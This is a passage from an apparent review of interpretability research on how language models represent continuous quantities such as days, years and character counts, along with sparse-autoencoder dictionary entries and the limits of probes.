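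They then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, no better than guessing, although its representations of days and months also form circles. A model can therefore have a well-ordered representation without being able to calculate with it.

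To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, the researchers changed the position on it, for example from Monday to Friday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation with one from a problem about Friday. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle and much less on the distance from the centre.

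The researchers found the circle for this experiment with a probe trained to look for one. In Mistral's layer 8, they compared it with the circle from the autoencoder, which needed no labels for the days. The autoencoder's circle worked slightly less well in layer 8 but much better when they applied it to layer 6, where the trained probe had almost no effect. So the probe did not merely impose the circle.

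But in the original plots the days are at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The first phrase moved the activation towards Sunday and the second moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

A point between Monday and Tuesday could represent a time between them or uncertainty about which of two separate days is relevant. Bhalla and colleagues cite evidence that the geometry of such representations reflects uncertainty. The same problem arose with forced choices between b and p. Phrases such as "noon on Monday" and "either Monday or Tuesday" might help to separate the two readings if they led to different positions or answers.

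Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations of Llama 3.1-8B in small steps from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. Some smoothness is guaranteed because the probabilities are a continuous function of the activations. Descriptions of temperature and names of colours also changed in a predictable order, which is more informative because a point between two values could have produced nonsense.

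### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a continuous code in a large model is about a whole number, the count of characters in a line of text. Some texts, such as old emails, start a new line whenever the next word would go past a fixed width. To predict these line breaks, a model has to keep count of the characters already in the line, but its input is tokens, which don't come with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

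When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to cover 95% of their variation. A straight-line probe could still predict the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, because it needs only one direction in which the curve advances steadily. It doesn't measure how the curve bends in other directions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

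Two interventions show that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. The second intervention used a line of 42 characters with a limit of 50, where the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the model's representation of the character count with the average representation for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

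The curve makes a comparison possible. The model also represents the width of earlier lines on a curve, and an attention head, a component that compares the current token with earlier ones, has to detect when the count is getting close to the width. In a simplified version, both are angles on a circle, θ for the count and ω for the width. If the head rotates the count by an angle δ before it compares them, the match is

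cos(ω − θ − δ)

which is highest when the width exceeds the count by δ. One head can therefore detect that the end of the line is near, whatever the width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the comparison would only multiply them. A line with 42 of 50 characters would score 2,100 and one with 60 of 80 would score 4,800, although the second has more room left.

The real heads do something very similar. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the rotation, the direction for each width has a cosine similarity close to 1 with the directions for counts slightly below it. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

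The model makes a discrete decision about whether the next word fits near the end of the network, after calculations on graded quantities. There, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

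Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the curve ripples. A straight line with 150 distinguishable positions would have to be very long, which is a problem in a transformer because its layers rescale their inputs. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. As a compromise, the model packs the curve into a few dimensions, where the similarity between two counts falls as they get further apart, becomes negative and then rises again. The four-dimensional row of the table above shows the same rebound. In a simulation, points that attracted their neighbours and repelled all other points settled into similar ripples.

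Character counts are whole numbers, but probes for the exact count were typically wrong by about 5 characters, so the codes for 42 and 43 overlap heavily. The representation is therefore not discrete at the scale of single characters. Like the human sense of number, it is a graded code for a discrete variable and becomes less precise for larger numbers.

### Distances along the curve

A continuous concept usually has distances between its values as well as an order. Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. This definition also covers discrete concepts. A concept that is simply present has one value, and a taxonomy has separate values whose distances follow the branches of a tree.

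Their theorem applies when, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two representations depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. The length of any path along the manifold is then proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the concept. Straight-line distances between representations can still mislead, because the manifold may bend back towards itself.

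One study tested whether distances between representations match distances between the things they represent, using colour names and dates in embeddings from an OpenAI model, and years in GPT-2. The colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. For dates, the distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. The match was weaker for colours.

The years from 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were spaced farther apart. A logarithmic scale fitted much better than an evenly spaced one, with a correlation of 0.99. It places each year according to log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, so the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the evenly spaced one had failed, so it needs testing on another model.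 If it holds up, a plausible explanation is that people write more about recent years and draw finer distinctions between them.

Modell and colleagues did not change any activations in this study, so it describes the shape of the representations but does not show that the models use that shape. They suggested steering along a manifold as a next step, which the Manifold Probe later made possible.

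### Covering a curve with dictionary entries

The study of character counts began with a dictionary of 10 million entries, produced by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these entries respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts two are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks.

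Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of entries is active everywhere on the manifold, and their strengths work as coordinates. In shattering, each entry is active only on its own stretch. In dilution, many entries overlap, and no small group represents the whole manifold.

They first tried autoencoders on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. When very few entries could be active at once, the shapes shattered. A moderate number captured them best, and a large number diluted them. They then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1-8B. Averaged over the manifolds and the autoencoders, accuracy kept rising as they used more entries, well past the number of dimensions a manifold occupies, which places these autoencoders in the diluted regime.

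Some entries for years respond to the last digit and so become active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. A single label could therefore be misleading, since a researcher who saw only an entry of the first type might label it "years ending in 9" and miss the timeline. But the entries also suggest that the timeline is only part of the concept, because the model apparently represents how people write years, using discrete digits, as well as how close together the years are.

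Changing one entry is also a poor way to move along a curve. Suppose the activation is at Wednesday on our circle of days and we add the entry for Thursday at equal strength. The result points halfway between the two days, but it is 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Adding more of Thursday brings the angle closer to Thursday's without ever reaching it, and moves the activation even further out. To stay on the circle, we would have to remove Wednesday at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains some of the disappointing results from steering models with single entries.

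If the entries belong together, researchers need a way to find the groups. Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction, but entries that cover distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which entries tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Both patterns can indicate a group, because entries that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve may rarely be active at the same time. In a small test with colours, days and temperatures, this method worked better than comparing directions. It also found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which appears to represent the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

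*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines the risk that covering a curve with many entries leaves fewer for other concepts. A yes-or-no feature needs only one entry, but extra entries keep reducing the error on a circle. If only one entry can be active at a time, the lowest possible average squared error for a circle of radius 1 is 0.18 with four entries, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. Training may therefore assign more entries to a common circle instead of giving one to a rare feature.

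Whether this matters depends on how quickly features become rarer and how quickly the error on a manifold falls as it gets more dictionary entries. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and a manifold with n entries has an error proportional to n^(−β), then common manifolds take a growing share of the dictionary as it grows when β is smaller than α. In one simulation with a single such manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries represented only 3 million features.

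A circle is unlikely to cause a problem this severe. Its error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is about 2, above the simulation's α of 0.5. For a manifold with D dimensions, β would be about 2/D by the same reasoning, so with that α the problem would start above four dimensions. Michaud and colleagues also found that their autoencoders stopped adding useful entries early when the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle. This may apply to real circles, since Engels and colleagues saw the radius of theirs vary with the feature's intensity. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes.

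### Is a curve just a list of directions?

A defender of one-dimensional features could accept all of these results and say that a manifold is only a group of such features. In one sense this must be right, because Modell's formula expresses the whole time curve as a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths. Engels and colleagues also agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace. They deny only that the subspace always has one dimension.

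Superposition may also let a model store a separate feature for every day, month and decade. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) argues that the number of sparse features a layer can store for the next layer to read linearly grows exponentially with the layer's number of neurons.

Engels and colleagues propose a test for whether a feature with several dimensions can be reduced to simpler features. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They expect latitude and longitude to meet the first condition and a one-hot code for dog breed to meet the second. A circle meets neither, so it is irreducible. Its two coordinates depend on each other, since a cosine of 1 requires a sine of 0, and they occur together, since both are nonzero at most angles.

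In practice the test measures degrees of reducibility, and it is based only on how the activations are distributed, not on how the model uses them. It also found few clear cases: among 1,000 groups of entries in GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th, and the researchers could not tell whether the other high-ranking groups had a meaning they had missed. Bhalla and colleagues regard manifolds as ubiquitous, but their examples are mostly concepts that people already think of as scales or cycles. It is still unclear how much of a model's knowledge has this form.

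Gurnee and colleagues take the middle position that the ten entries and the curve describe the same thing, which seems right for character counts. Apart from reconstruction error, either description is complete, but the list of entries is more complicated because it turns one rotation into many interactions between pairs of entries. Describing the count with the list also doesn't make it discrete, because the strengths of the entries still vary continuously.

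### Concepts chosen in advance

Most of this evidence depends on a researcher deciding what to look for. The main difficulties with trained probes, according to *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), are that they need many labelled examples, cover only the classes in those examples, and can find information that the model never uses. The paper works with vision-language models, where a probe for blue gives no information about yellow even if both belong to one space of colours. Its alternative is to ask the model a question about an image and use a linear function to approximate how the model computes the answer.

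The Manifold Probe avoids part of the second difficulty because it covers a whole range of values, but it needs even more data. Modell estimates that the largest models might require tens of thousands of examples. A researcher also has to know which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues started with linear probes and made little progress, partly because they hadn't yet separated the current count from the line width. They worked out what to measure only after finding clues in the dictionary entries.

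The choice of method can also bias the result towards a continuum. The Manifold Probe builds its functions from smooth curves and penalizes sharp bends, so the time curve it finds will be continuous however the model represents time. If Llama 2 stored each decade as a separate point, the probe would join the points with a smooth line. Modell chose the strength of the penalty from the data, which allows fairly steep changes, but a smooth curve is still not evidence that Llama 2's representation has no gaps.

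A fairer comparison would fit two versions of φ to the same works, one smooth and one that changes only between decades, and test which better predicts new activations. The smooth version should predict better if the model distinguishes years within a decade, such as 1971 and 1978. A third version, a smooth curve with added jumps between decades, would show whether the model represents both the continuum and the categories.
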